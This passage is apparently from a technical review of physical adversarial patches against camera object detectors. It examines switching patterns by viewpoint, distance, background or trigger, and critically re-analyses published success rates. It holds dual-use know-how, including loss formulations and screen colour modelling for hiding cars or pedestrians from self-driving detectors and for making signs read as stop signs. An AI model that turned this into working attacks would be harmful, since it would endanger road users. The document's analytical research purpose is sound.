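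The two sides are equal if the same patch is best in every group. This is nearly true when the groups hardly differ, as when one car follows another at a constant distance. It is exactly true when the patch is visible in only one group, because the pattern doesn't affect the loss when the camera can't see it.

A car with two screens may not need to switch patterns. If a camera behind the car sees only the rear screen and a camera at the side sees only the side screen, each screen can permanently show the pattern that suits the viewpoints it is visible from. Switching can help only if the same screen is seen from different angles, such as a rear screen seen square-on and then at 45 degrees.

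The argument also assumes that cameras see the screen from only one viewpoint at a time. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Multi-Camera Systems*, Răduţoiu, Sperl and colleagues (2023) studied a set-up modelled on a self-driving car, with three cameras in a row between the side mirrors. If the outer two are two metres apart and the patch is four metres straight ahead, they see it from about 14 degrees to either side. A screen can't show each camera a different pattern, so the attack needs one that works from all three positions. The researchers trained a fixed patch to do this by rendering it on various 3D objects from random camera positions, and report that it was 11% more effective against the three cameras than earlier methods.

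### Fewer training frames for each patch

The inequality compares the best possible patches, but training only produces patches that work well on the available frames. Dividing 471 frames into four groups leaves about 118 in each. A patch trained on so few may fit incidental details of those frames, such as a reflection on the bodywork, and do worse in a new video. Training can also produce a poor patch even if a much better one exists.

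The same problem arises outside computer vision. *Three Approaches for Personalization with Applications to Federated Learning* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a phone keyboard that has to complete "I live in the state of". A model trained on everyone's text suggests the same state to all users, while a model trained on one person's text has too little data to learn from. One of the paper's solutions is to group the users and train a model for each group.

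They derive an upper limit on how much worse such models can do than the best possible ones. One term in it comes from the shortage of data:

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,q}{m}\log\frac{e\,m}{d}},$$

where $q$ is the number of groups, $m$ is the total number of training examples, $e$ is Euler's number and $d$ measures how flexible the model is. Going from one group to four doubles this term. Another term measures how much the users within a group differ from each other, and it shrinks as the groups get smaller. The best number of groups therefore lies somewhere in between, and Mansour and colleagues suggest trying several and choosing the best on examples held back from training.

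The same trade-off applies to switching, with viewpoints in place of users and patches in place of models, so adding patches can make the result worse. But the formula can't predict the best number of patches. A patch has many thousands of adjustable values, far more than there are frames, which makes the limit too high to be useful. The formula also assumes independent examples, and neighbouring video frames are almost identical.

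### Showing the wrong patch

A switched patch also has to be on the screen at the right moment. Suppose a general patch succeeds in 70% of all frames. A patch made for one group of views succeeds in 90% of the frames in that group but in only 30% elsewhere. If the screen shows the right patch in a share $a$ of the frames, switching has a success rate of

$$90\%\cdot a+30\%\cdot(1-a)=30\%+60\%\cdot a.$$

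This exceeds the general patch's 70% only if $a$ is more than two thirds. Switching succeeds in 78% of frames if the right patch is shown in 80% of them, but in only 60% if the right patch is shown in half.

For a general patch with success rate $g$, a matched one with $m$ and a mismatched one with $b$, the break-even point is

$$a=\frac{g-b}{m-b}.$$

A better general patch is harder for switching to outperform. If the general patch succeeds in 80% of frames instead of 70%, the screen has to show the right patch more than five sixths of the time for switching to do better. If the general patch stays at 70% but a mismatched patch succeeds in 60% of frames, showing the right patch more than one third of the time is enough.

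Delays alone can cause many errors. At walking pace, four metres from the car, the view changes by about 20 degrees per second, so a screen that reacts half a second late shows the wrong patch for 10 degrees after each change. Over a quarter-circle, one change affects 11% of the frames and three changes affect 33%, which would cancel the whole benefit in the first example. The loss would probably be smaller in practice, because a patch is unlikely to fail completely just outside its group.

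Tarchoun, Alouani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks in a Multi-view Setting*, measured how much less effective a patch is outside the view it was trained for. They photographed 18 people from seven angles and two distances, trained patches against YOLOv2 with the method of Thys and colleagues, and pasted them into the photographs with the correct perspective. One patch was trained on only the 90-degree view, and another on both the 90-degree and 60-degree views. The table gives the share of people that YOLOv2 still found, compared with everyone when there was no patch.

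| Viewing angle | Trained at 90° | Trained at 90° and 60° |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 71% | 65% |
| 30° | 75% | 72% |
| 60° | 92% | 100% |
| 90° | 39% | 28% |
| 120° | 93% | 96% |
| 150° | 93% | 82% |
| 175° | 83% | 83% |

The first patch hid 61% of the people at the angle it was trained for, but only 8% and 7% at 30 degrees to either side. Both off-angle rates are worse than the 30% in the invented example. The figures are rough because there are at most 36 photographs per angle.

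Even a patch made for 60 degrees might have failed there, because a patch looks narrower from that angle whatever its pattern. The second column supports this explanation, since adding the 60-degree view to the training didn't help at all at 60 degrees. Tarchoun and colleagues didn't train a patch on that view alone, which would be needed to estimate the benefit of switching.

They also used Wildtrack, a set of recordings of pedestrians by seven cameras. With a patch on people's fronts, the share of people found fell by 94% in the view used to place the patch, and by 47%, 48% and 84% in three other views. A patch on people's backs lowered the share by 78% in the view used to place it, but by only 9% in another. Even without patches, YOLOv2 found between 8% and 44% of the people in these crowded scenes, so the photographs are the clearer test.

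In *Can 3D Adversarial Logos Cloak Humans?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2020) show the potential gain from a specialised pattern in simulation. They put adversarial patterns shaped like the letters G and H on 3D models of people. They trained and tested some patterns at a single angle, and others at 21 angles between −10 and 10 degrees. Without a pattern, the detectors missed the person in 1% of pictures.

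| Detector and letter | One angle | 21 angles |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, H | 86% | 88% |
| YOLOv3, H | 91% | 74% |
| YOLOv2, G | 79% | 67% |
| YOLOv3, G | 60% | 41% |

The specialised patterns succeeded more often in three of the four cases, by about 11 points on average over all four. Some of that difference may arise because the single angle is an easier view than the other 20.

Patterns trained at one angle also remained effective when Wang, Zhou and colleagues turned the model by up to 10 degrees, so switching slightly too late may reduce the success rate only a little. But when they tested a pattern trained between −10 and 10 degrees over a range of 100 degrees, its success rate fell towards zero at the ends, possibly because part of the letter was out of the picture. If a specialised pattern succeeds 79% of the time, a general one 68%, and a mismatched one never, the screen has to show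 the right pattern in about 86% of frames to match the general pattern's success rate.

### Screens on a parked car

In a preprint, Hoory and colleagues used a car in a garage with a flat screen on its rear and, for some tests, another on its left side. They cut the training video into 471 frames and marked the screens' corners in every frame by hand, so that the training program could paste in the patterns with the correct perspective.

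Since these frames came from a walk round the car, training included real slanted views. The program also varied brightness, contrast and noise. It used a loss from Thys and colleagues, based on the objectness score, the class score or their product.

In the physical tests, Hoory and colleagues changed the patterns by hand according to the camera's position. They considered automatic camera location outside the scope of the study. They were aiming for a value of $a$ close to 1 in the formula above, so their results don't include the errors an automatic system might make.

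Their algorithm decides how many patches to use as follows:

1. It trains one set of patches on all the training frames and measures the success rate on the test frames.
2. It divides both sets of frames into two groups by viewing angle and trains new patches for each group.
3. It measures the success rate again, with each group's own patches in the test frames.
4. If the rate has risen, it divides the frames into one more group and repeats the process. Otherwise it stops and returns the previous patches.

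This algorithm starts every new patch from random pixels, so a new patch may work less well on its own group than the general patch it replaces. The algorithm also chooses the number of groups using the test frames, which makes the final success rate higher than it would be on a new video. Choosing the number on a separate set of frames, as Mansour and colleagues recommend, would have avoided this second problem.

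### One screen or two

Hoory and colleagues first tested how much a second screen helps. Each screen showed a fixed pattern, and a frame counted as a success if YOLOv2 didn't detect a car.

| Loss used in training | One screen, on the rear | Two screens, on the rear and side |
|---|---|---|
| Objectness | 24.8% | 28.5% |
| Class | 37.0% | 62.4% |
| Product | 43.4% | 74.0% |

With the product loss, the second screen added about 31 percentage points. This fits the geometry, because with one screen the side of the car carries no pattern. But the second screen also hides part of the bodywork, and the table doesn't show how much each effect contributed.

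Surprisingly, lowering objectness was the weakest method here, although it hid people best in the experiment by Thys and colleagues. One reason could be the lenient way of counting, which favours patches that change the label. Hoory and colleagues examined the detector's output and were surprised that the product patches hardly lowered the objectness scores. They concluded that training had mostly lowered the probability of the label "car" because that was easier.

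### From one patch to four

They then tested how many patches each screen should switch between. When they pasted the patches into frames digitally, switching helped in most cases, but dividing the views into more than three groups lowered the success rate. In the first physical attempt, the attack nearly always failed at wide angles, where the sides of the car came into view, and it usually worked only while the camera captured most of the rear.

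Hoory and colleagues therefore used both screens and tested the rear and side views separately. This table gives the results for a 45-degree range of rear views. The row for one patch repeats the figures from the two-screen column above.

| Patches per screen | Objectness | Class | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.5% | 62.4% | 74.0% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 81.0% | 67.6% |
| 3 | 29.4% | 35.4% | 63.7% |
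| 4 | 25.1% | 17.4% | 51.9% |

The best result rose from 74% with fixed patches to 81% with two patches per screen, but the two results used different losses. With the same loss, switching between two patches raised the result by 12 points for objectness and 19 for class, but lowered it by 6 for the product. Four patches did worse than one under all three losses. This may be because each patch had too few training frames, but unlucky training runs could also explain it.

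The 81% is also the highest of 12 measurements, and the highest of several measurements tends to overstate the true success rate. If all 12 combinations really succeeded in 70% of frames and chance moved each measurement by a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest would still average about 78%. The overstatement may be smaller here because the true rates clearly differ. It still affects the fixed patches less, because their best result is the highest of only three.

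The seven-point difference also amounts to only seven frames in a 100-frame clip, or about a third of a second at 20 frames per second. It could arise simply because the detector lost the car slightly earlier in one recording than in another.

From the left side of the car, switching was a clear failure:

| Patches per screen | Objectness | Class | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 9.5% | 90% |
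| 2 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

With the product loss, the success rate dropped from 90% to 12% when a second patch was added. Using the original patch in both halves of the range would have kept the rate at 90%, so at least one of the new patches must have been far worse than what was possible, or something else went wrong in the recording. Either way, single runs in this experiment can differ by much more than the seven points that switching gained from the rear.

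Hoory and colleagues conclude, more modestly, that the rear view needs two patches and the side view needs only one. Their figures are compatible with that, but each comes from one training run and apparently one recording, so they are also compatible with switching having no reliable effect in this set-up.

### A quarter-circle around the car

In the last main test, Hoory and colleagues combined the best patches from the rear and side tests into an attack covering 90 degrees. They later repeated the test with patches trained against all vehicle labels, in sunlight, and with YOLOv3. The table shows the results.

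| Test over 90 degrees | Objectness | Class | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garage, success if "car" is not reported | 40.0% | 41.3% | 80.0% |
| Garage, success if no car, bus or truck is reported | 44.3% | 35.2% | 72.0% |
| Outdoors at noon on a sunny day | 15.0% | 21.6% | 23.2% |
| YOLOv3 instead of YOLOv2 | 10.5% | 13.8% | 11.7% |

The 80% result is the most relevant to a moving camera because it covers the widest range of views in the physical tests. But there is no result for one fixed pair of patterns over the same 90 degrees, so we can't tell how much of the 80% comes from switching, and it could be very little. With the product loss, one patch worked better than two in both the rear and side tests, so an attack using only those patches would have needed to switch just once. It's unclear whether the run did this, because its description also mentions combining patches trained with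 different losses.

The results for the objectness patches show how much the measurements vary. In the separate tests, their best success rates were 40% from the rear and 0% from the side. If each view made up half of the quarter-circle, the combined attack should have succeeded in about 20% of the frames, but it succeeded in 40%.

With the patches in the second row, the detector mostly reported cakes, boats, people and traffic lights. The objectness column again suggests random variation. Objectness doesn't depend on the label, so adding "bus" and "truck" to the loss only triples the objectness term relative to the smoothness term. The objectness patches in the first two rows should therefore be very similar, and the stricter count should give a lower rate, but the rate was four points higher.

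### Where the 90% comes from

The study's abstract gives a success rate of up to 90% over a wide range of viewing angles, right after describing how the patches switch. The two results in the study that match that number, the side-view test with the product loss and a digital test of screen sizes, both used fixed patches.

The highest physical success rates with switching were 81% over 45 degrees and 80% over 90 degrees. Later surveys give the impression that switching did better. The survey by Wang and colleagues and *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) both describe screens that change their pattern with the surroundings and then report that YOLOv2 missed the car in about 90% of the frames.

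### How much the screens hide by themselves

A screen on the rear of a car covers the boot lid and perhaps the number plate, and its brightness changes how the car looks. Hoory and colleagues do not report a control test with a blank screen or one showing random noise, so their success rates may include frames in which any screen would have hidden the car from the detector.

The side-view results happen to fill part of this gap. With the objectness patches, YOLOv2 detected the car in every frame, even though the screens were in the same places. Covering that part of the car was therefore not enough to hide it, so the 90% for the product patch must come mostly from its pattern. From the rear, the lowest success rate was 17.4%, with four class patches, which suggests that the screens alone hid the car in at most about a sixth of the frames. This limit is rough because a plain white screen might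 affect the camera's exposure differently from a colourful one.

More recent tests have included proper controls. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a test in which a phone filmed a pedestrian from inside a car approaching at about 7 kilometres per hour. When the pedestrian held a blank sheet of paper, the detector found them with a confidence above 0.9. When they held an A4-sized adversarial patch instead, YOLOv4-tiny missed them throughout the last four metres, for more than two seconds. *AdvDyn* (2026), which tests an infrared patch, reports that the detector found 98.7% of targets that had no patch, at distances of 2 to 8 metres and angles of up to 45 degrees.

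Hoory and colleagues also tested different screen sizes by digitally pasting a fixed patch onto the rear of the car in frames filmed between −60 and 60 degrees. A patch the size of a 28-inch screen, which covers 15% of the rear, succeeded in more than 90% of the frames. Smaller patches did much worse and larger ones only slightly better. Without a control for each size, we don't know how much of the improvement came from the extra pixels and how much from hiding more of the car.

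This digital test may be the study's strongest evidence against the need for switching. A single patch succeeded in more than 90% of the frames over a range of 120 degrees, so a second patch could add less than 10 percentage points. In the physical test with one screen, a fixed patch trained with the same loss succeeded in only 43% of the frames. The two tests may have covered different angles, but the gap suggests that viewpoint wasn't the main difficulty. The patch probably lost much of its effect between the image file and the camera, through reflections, brightness and the way a phone records a screen, and switching to another pattern doesn't solve that problem.

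### Other cars, other detectors and sunlight

The training frames showed only one car, a Hyundai Elantra. When Hoory and colleagues repeated the 90-degree test with two other cars, the attack succeeded in 71% of the frames with a Fiat Tipo and 51% with a Toyota Corolla. They think colour explains the difference, because the Fiat looked more like the car used in training. This is a guess, since they tested only two other cars, which also differ in shape. They expect that training on cars of various types and colours would help.

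The patches didn't work on Fast R-CNN or Mask R-CNN, whose structure is very different from YOLO's. YOLOv3 is much closer to YOLOv2, but the success rate on it over the quarter-circle was still at most 13.8%. Hoory and colleagues report that the attack on YOLOv3 failed from the side but worked very well from the rear, which is hard to reconcile with the overall rate. If rear views made up half the frames and the attack never succeeded in the other half, its success rate from the rear would be at most 27.6%.

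Sunlight had a similarly large effect. At noon on a sunny day, the best success rate over the quarter-circle fell from 80% to 23.2%. The sun brightened the whole scene and reflected off the screens, so the camera hardly recorded the patterns. The random brightness changes during training apparently hadn't prepared the patches for this. A printed patch would also reflect the sun, though probably less than a glossy screen, and daylight would brighten it rather than wash it out. Hoory and colleagues didn't test prints, so it's unclear whether a fixed printed patch would have done better outdoors than a switched one on a screen.

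## Switching by distance, background or trigger

Two later experiments allow a more direct comparison of switched and fixed patches than Hoory and colleagues' garage experiment. One changes the patch with distance, and the other changes it with the background. Other researchers use patterns that appear only briefly, take effect only when triggered or serve several goals, mostly for reasons other than hiding an object in more frames.

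### Three patches for three distances

Chahe, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*, put a screen on the side of a small robot car. At an indoor intersection, this car met a second robot car carrying a camera. The target was a roadside traffic sign, so the patch had to change the detector's output for an object it didn't touch. The attack was white-box, against a YOLOv5 model that the team had retrained on about 1,800 pictures.

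The patch was not meant to hide the sign. It was meant to make the detector label it as a stop sign, so that the camera car would halt and let the other car through. Training therefore maximised the average of

$$p_i \cdot o_i \cdot \text{IoU}_i$$

over the leading candidate boxes near the sign. Here $p_i$ is the probability of the label "stop sign", $o_i$ is the objectness score, and $\text{IoU}_i$ is the overlap between the predicted box and the sign's real box. The overlap matters because a self-driving car may check its camera's detections against lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. A badly placed box with values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 scores only 0.22. A well-placed one with 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8 scores 0.45, although the detector is less sure of its label.

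The team recorded pictures and lidar positions together and sorted the frames into three groups by how far the screen and the sign were from the camera. They trained one patch for each group, and a fixed patch on all the frames for the same number of rounds. The screen switched between the three group patches according to the camera car's position. An attack succeeded in a frame if YOLOv5 reported a stop sign instead of the real sign with a confidence above 0.5. The test covered about 1,000 frames per sign.

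| Real sign | Switched patch | Fixed patch on the screen | Printed patch | No patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight | 39.9% | 30.0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Turn | 27.4% | 22.1% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 18.0% | 15.2% | 2.0% | 0% |

Switching patches did better than a fixed patch for all three signs, by 6 points on average. This is stronger evidence than the garage experiment, because the switched and fixed patches used the same screen and the same loss. The size of the gain is less certain. Even with 1,000 independent frames for each patch, the difference for the pedestrian sign would have a standard error of about 1.7 points, so its 2.8-point gain could be sampling error. The real uncertainty is larger because video frames are not independent. Sampling error is less likely to explain the 9.9-point gain for the go-straight sign, though an unlucky training run for the fixed patch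 could have contributed.

Chahe and colleagues also plotted the successful frames by distance. The fixed patch worked mainly at short range, while the switched patch lost less of its effect further away. One would expect separate patches to help there, because a single pattern trained on all the frames has to work at several sizes.

However, these figures are for mislabelling, where the patch had to raise the score of one specific label in one specific place. That is harder than hiding an object, which only requires pushing scores below a threshold. The experiment didn't test hiding, and switching might help with it either more or less than with mislabelling.

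The printed patches do not represent fixed patches in general well. Chahe and colleagues attribute the printed patches' failure to the non-printability term in the loss, which restricted the colours. But the screen patches also emitted light rather than reflecting it, and they used a model of how the camera would record them. The fair comparison for switching is with the fixed patch on the same screen.

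### Displayed and recorded colour

When a screen displays a patch, the camera records colours that differ from those in the image file. The screen's black areas reflect the room, the camera adjusts its exposure, and the lens blurs sharp edges. If $g$ stands for all these changes, the detector $f$ receives $g(p)$ instead of the pattern $p$. Training should therefore minimise $L(f(g(p)))$ rather than $L(f(p))$.

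Chahe and colleagues approximated $g$ with a small neural network called SIT-Net, which has only two convolutional layers. They showed many patch-like images on the screen, photographed them, and trained the network to turn each original into its photograph. Its loss was

$$L = L_{\text{MSE}} + \alpha L_{\text{P}} + \beta L_{\text{TV}},$$

where $L_{\text{MSE}}$ compares the predicted and real photographs pixel by pixel, $L_{\text{P}}$ compares the features that an existing image network computes from them, and $L_{\text{TV}}$ favours smooth pictures. During patch training, every pattern passed through SIT-Net before the program pasted it into a frame. SIT-Net is differentiable, so the program could work out which displayed colours would produce the recorded colours it needed. Xu and colleagues had done much the same for printed shirts with their colour formula.

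Without SIT-Net, both the switched and the fixed patches still worked in simulation, but their success rate on the real screen fell to zero. The patches were sharper and more clearly coloured in simulation than on camera, so training had relied on details that never reached the detector.

Patches can still affect the detector when their success rate is exactly zero. Suppose a pattern has dark and bright areas with values of 0.1 and 0.9, and the camera records them as 0.35 and 0.75, which halves the contrast. If this lowers the score for "stop sign" from 0.8 to 0.45, the attack fails at a threshold of 0.5, and if it fails this way in every frame, the success rate is zero. These patches probably had little margin above the threshold, since they failed in most frames even with SIT-Net.

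Modelling the screen's colours therefore mattered more than switching. It raised the switched patches' success rates from zero to between 18% and 40%, while switching added 3 to 10 percentage points. Randomly changing brightness and contrast during training, as in the garage experiment, cannot replace such a model, because it prepares a patch for variation but doesn't correct a consistent error in one direction.

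In *SLAP*, Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020) projected patterns onto a stop sign, where the recorded colour depends on both the sign's own colour and the projected one. They projected a series of plain colours, recorded the results, and fitted a small network to predict the recorded colour from the other two. Because a projector can only add light, the range of available colours is narrow, and most projections on the red part of a stop sign still look reddish.

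The range shrinks further as the surroundings get brighter. A projector that matches the ambient light can double the brightness of the area it lights. In sunlight 20 times as strong, it adds only 5%, and the camera hardly records a pattern. In dim indoor light, three of the four networks that Lovisotto and colleagues tested failed to recognise the stop sign in more than 99% of frames, but the attack's success rate fell quickly as they increased the ambient light. Mask R-CNN, a two-stage detector, was harder to fool and sometimes recognised a stop sign from its octagonal outline alone.

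They also noticed that when the projected colour changed, the colour recorded by the camera took a few frames to settle. The argument for switching leaves out this delay, which happens only once with a fixed pattern. If the camera needed five frames, three changes during a 90-frame walk around a quarter-circle would affect 15 frames, or 17% of the total. The patch may still work in some of those frames, and the delay depends on the camera, but a switched patch has to make up for whatever it loses there.

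### Patterns for fields and cities

*AdvDyn* changes the patch's pattern according to the background instead of the viewpoint. It attacks person detectors that use thermal infrared images, which show the heat that surfaces radiate as shades of grey. The patch is a coarse grid in which some cells look warm and others cool.

The background should matter because the loss used to train these patches makes the network's features for the person resemble its features for the surroundings, which differ from place to place. According to *AdvDyn*, buildings produce long, regular edges, foliage produces fine texture, and a pattern has to disturb the features that dominate in its setting. This explanation is plausible, but the physical tests changed whole scenes rather than texture alone, so they don't isolate the cause.

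Viewpoint was a much smaller problem in these tests. Indoors, one general fixed patch made YOLOv5 miss people in 98.2% of frames at two metres, 90.1% at eight metres, and 91.6% from 45 degrees to either side. Switching patches by distance or angle could therefore have added at most 10 percentage points indoors. The same patch did worse outdoors, particularly in cities.

The next table shows the success rates of three fixed patches. A patch succeeds when the detector misses the person. The last column weights fields and cities equally.

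| Fixed pattern | Indoors | Fields | Cities | Average of fields and cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 94.45% | 82.42% | 52.78% | 67.6% |
| Made for fields | 93.26% | 91.18% | 31.03% | 61.1% |
| Made for cities | 93.68% | 68.57% | 80.43% | 74.5% |
| Matching pattern in each place | – | 91.18% | 80.43% | 85.8% |

An attack can be much less successful when its pattern is used in the wrong place. The pattern made for fields succeeded in 91% of cases in fields but 31% in cities, well below the general pattern. Using the matching pattern in each place gains 11 points over using the city pattern everywhere, and 18 points over using the general pattern. The 11-point gain is the better measure of the benefit of switching, because the city pattern has a higher average than the general one.

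The pattern made for the city beat the general one across both settings, which is odd. The best possible general pattern would do at least as well as the city pattern, because it could be the same pattern. So either the general patch was not trained as well as it could have been, or its training pictures differed too much from the test scenes. The same problem can arise whenever a switched patch is compared with a single weak one.

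*AdvDyn* reports a 28.4% improvement over the general patch in fields, which also needs correcting because the success rates in its table differ by 8.8 points. Its figure for cities, 27.65 points, is correct.

### How much the tunable device gains

None of the patches in that table changed during use. For switching, the researchers built a device that can change its pattern, and they tested it with one pattern for fields and one for cities.

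| Pattern on the device | Fields | Cities | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made for fields | 82.35% | 41.67% | 62.0% |
| Made for cities | 68.63% | 56.25% | 62.4% |
| Matching pattern in each place | 82.35% | 56.25% | 69.3% |

With fields and cities weighted equally, switching patterns succeeds in 69.3% of cases and the better single pattern in 62.4%, a gain of about 7 points. *AdvDyn* puts the benefit at 13 to 15% because it compares the matching pattern with the wrong one within each setting, where the difference is 13.7 points in fields and 14.6 in cities. A device that never switches is in the wrong setting only part of the time.

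Other weights don't make it any larger. If fields make up a share $w$ of the cases, switching beats the field pattern by $14.6(1-w)$ points and the city pattern by $13.7w$ points. The gain over the better of the two is therefore

$$\min\{14.6\,(1-w),\ 13.7\,w\},$$

which is never more than about 7.1. Someone who spends 90% of the time in fields would gain only 1.5 points by switching, because the field pattern is nearly always the right one anyway.

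Even the 7-point gain is uncertain. The four success rates are consistent with test sets of 51 pictures in fields and 48 in cities. If those were the sizes, the matching pattern succeeded in only seven more pictures than the wrong one in each setting. Either difference could be due to chance, though chance is less likely to favour the matching pattern in both settings. The test also didn't compare the device with a general pattern, and a good one could have reduced the gain.

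The figures also assume that the right pattern is always chosen. *AdvDyn* leaves automatic recognition of the surroundings to future work. Recognizing the surroundings should be easier than following a viewpoint, because a background usually changes more slowly than the angle between a camera and a passing object. If the right pattern were chosen in 90% of cases in both settings, the average success rate would be 67.9%, still 5 points better than either pattern alone.

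The abstract gives a much higher success rate for switching, up to 91.55%, but the device never came close to this in the physical tests. The nearest result, 91.18%, came from the fixed patch made for fields. The fixed patch made for cities also had a higher average success rate (74.5%) than the switching device (69.3%). One likely reason is that the device had only half as many cells as the fixed patches. In a digital test, the coarser grid lowered the success rate by about 7 points. A fixed patch can thus do as well as a switching one, or better, if the technology needed for switching makes the pattern coarser.

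### Patterns that appear only briefly

Lovisotto and colleagues changed the pattern over time for a different reason, to make the attack more selective and harder to trace. A projection can appear on a stop sign when a particular car approaches and disappear afterwards, whereas a printed patch affects every car that passes and stays there for others to find. While the projection is on, it works like a fixed patch.

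Its results are relevant to switching by distance because the same projection worked in dim indoor light from 1 to 12 metres away and from up to 30 degrees to either side. The researchers then tested it outdoors shortly before sunset, with a car approaching slowly from 18 metres until the sign left the picture at about 7 metres. YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN each missed the sign in more than 77% of frames, even though the pattern had come from the indoor experiment.

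To cover this range, Lovisotto and colleagues used large cells of a single colour and trained the pattern on signs of many sizes. They had no reason to try a separate pattern for each distance, so the study doesn't show whether that would have helped. But where one pattern already works in nearly every frame, as it did on this flat sign in dim light, a second pattern can add little.

### Patches that wait for a trigger

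A patch can also stay the same while the scene or the camera changes around it. In *TPatch*, Zhu, Ji and colleagues (2024) designed a printed patch that has no effect on a normal picture but hides an object when the picture is blurred in a certain way. Sound can cause this blur by disturbing the motion sensors a camera uses to stabilise its image. Other drivers would see the same patch, but their cars would detect the object as usual.

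Training has to reward both behaviours. Leaving out the terms for appearance and box position, the loss for hiding an object is

$$L=-\log(1-s_1)-\lambda\log s_0,$$

where $s_1$ is the object's highest score with the trigger, $s_0$ is its score without the trigger, and $\lambda$ sets how much normal detection counts. With $\lambda=1$, a patch that gives scores of 0.1 with the trigger and 0.9 without it has a loss of 0.21. A patch that always hides the object, with a score of 0.1 in both cases, has a loss of 2.41. It would be the more effective patch for evasion, but this loss rejects it.

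The extra requirement can't make hiding easier, because a patch that must minimise only the first term can always do at least as well on that term as one that must minimise both. The inequality is reversed for switched patches, which benefit because each pattern has fewer requirements to meet.

In simulation, Zhu and colleagues counted a success only if the patch hid the object when the trigger was present and left it detectable otherwise. By this definition, the average success rate for hiding was 88.4% across three detectors. In their test of simulated vibrations, unintended blurs set off the patch at an average rate of about 1%.

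For the physical results, Zhu and colleagues use a more generous measure, the highest success rate in any run of 150 consecutive frames. They report 100% for hiding an object and 86.4% for creating a false one. An attack that succeeds in 150 consecutive frames of a 450-frame video and fails in the rest would score 100% on this measure, although its success rate over the whole video is 33%. A long unbroken run may matter to a system that tracks objects, but these figures can't be compared directly with the success rates of switched patches.

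### One patch with several goals

*SwitchPatch* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to patches with more than one effect. The printed pattern stays the same, but a visible change in the scene, such as coloured light on the patch or an object beside it, determines whether the detector recognises a sign normally, misses it or mislabels it.

They argue that such a patch is possible because a continuous loss always has a minimum over a closed and bounded set of patterns. This is true, but it guarantees only that a best patch exists. The best patch may still be bad at every one of its goals. Their other argument is more informative. If $S_k$ is the set of patterns that achieve goal $k$, a patch with $N$ goals has to lie in

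$$S_1\cap S_2\cap\dots\cap S_N,$$

and each added goal can only make this set smaller or leave it as it was.

The digital results fit this. Jiang and colleagues tested three detectors on two collections of photographs, with a nearby object as the trigger. When the patch had to switch between normal detection and hiding, it did both correctly in 69.9% to 88.0% of cases. When it had to switch between two attacks, it achieved both in only 41.6% to 54.9%. Part of this drop comes from one attack being weaker than the other. The weaker attack worked in 44% to 59% of cases, and the stronger one in 79% to 93%. The weaker one was probably mislabelling, which is harder than hiding.

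This is indirect evidence for the idea behind switched patches, since a pattern designed to produce several effects seems to produce at least one of them less well. But the evidence comes from combining different effects, such as hiding and mislabelling. For a fixed patch that only has to hide a car, the requirements of different viewpoints may conflict much less, because the intended effect is the same from every side.

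The gap between simulated and recorded colour appeared again when Jiang and colleagues moved to printed patches and real coloured light. Depending on the detector, the patches met all their goals in 71.9% to 85.9% of cases in simulation, but in only 36.7% to 48.7% in the physical test. The researchers suspect that the real light differed in colour from the simulated light and that they couldn't control its strength precisely enough. Hiding still succeeded in more than 96% of cases, while mislabelling dropped to between 59% and 69%. Mislabelling again seems to depend more on the exact colours, which is another reason not to apply the results of Chahe and colleagues to hiding.

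### 3D models that look different from each side

A digital model can show each viewpoint its own pattern without any switching in time. Hull, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities*, used splats whose colour depends on the direction from which the camera sees them. In the simplest version, the brightness of a splat seen from direction $\mathbf d=(d_x,d_y,d_z)$ is

$$c(\mathbf d)=a_0+a_1d_x+a_2d_y+a_3d_z.$$

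With $a_0=0.4$, $a_3=0.3$ and the other two values at zero, the splat's brightness is 0.4 from the side and 0.7 from directly above. The usual version has nine such numbers for each colour channel and can represent more complicated changes.

Hull and colleagues built a model of a car from pictures taken at 210 camera positions. The car looked normal from 110 of them, like road surface from 80 overhead, and like a stop sign from 20 behind it. YOLOv8 missed the car in 78 of the 80 overhead views and found it in 80 of the 110 normal views.

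Many of the 78 misses might have happened without the attack, because detectors trained on everyday photographs often have trouble with overhead views. Hull and colleagues report no control with the ordinary texture seen from above, so the misses can't all count as successes. Their follow-up, *ComplicitSplat*, controls for this by counting only views in which the detector finds the unaltered object. Across six detectors, making a car look like road from above succeeded in 51% of 509 such views, and making it look like grass succeeded in 65%. In the same work, YOLOv8's average precision from above is only 31 for the unaltered car, but it falls to 2 for the car disguised as grass, so the attack clearly has an effect.

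The hiding also did not depend on colours that change with direction. When *ComplicitSplat* removed this property from the splats, YOLOv8's average precision for the grass-covered car was 3, almost the same as before. A car's roof is visible mainly from above, so an ordinary roof texture can do most of the hiding from that angle. The changing colours helped keep the car looking normal from other directions.

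These models come close to ideal switching, since the right pattern is always in view and there is no delay. They can also show two cameras different patterns at the same moment, which a screen can't do. But the switching happens only inside a 3D file, so the danger is that someone alters a model that others use to train or test a robot. *ComplicitSplat* excludes printed objects from its scope. Neither study compared the view-dependent colours with the best single texture for hiding the car from every side, so the 78 misses are not evidence that a switched patch on a real car would hide it in more frames than a fixed one.

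## From missed frames to lost tracks

Most of the success rates so far are per frame. But a car that brakes for pedestrians, or a security camera that follows someone through a station, rarely reacts to a single frame. It links detections over time into tracks, and whether a given number of missed frames deletes a track depends on when they occur.

### How a tracker links detections

The commonest method is tracking by detection. A detector processes each frame by itself, and a second program, the tracker, connects the results. For every new frame, the tracker goes through these steps:

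1. It predicts where each tracked object should now be. The usual tool is a Kalman filter, which stores the position, size and shape of the object's box and how fast they are changing. If the centre of a box was at pixel 200 and moves 6 pixels per frame, the filter predicts 206.
2. It compares the predicted boxes with the detected ones, usually by how much they overlap, and chooses the pairing with the best total match.
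3. It corrects the position and speed of each matched track. A track without a match simply moves on to its predicted position.
4. It starts a new track when an unmatched object has appeared in $H$ consecutive frames, and deletes an old track after $R$ consecutive frames without a match.

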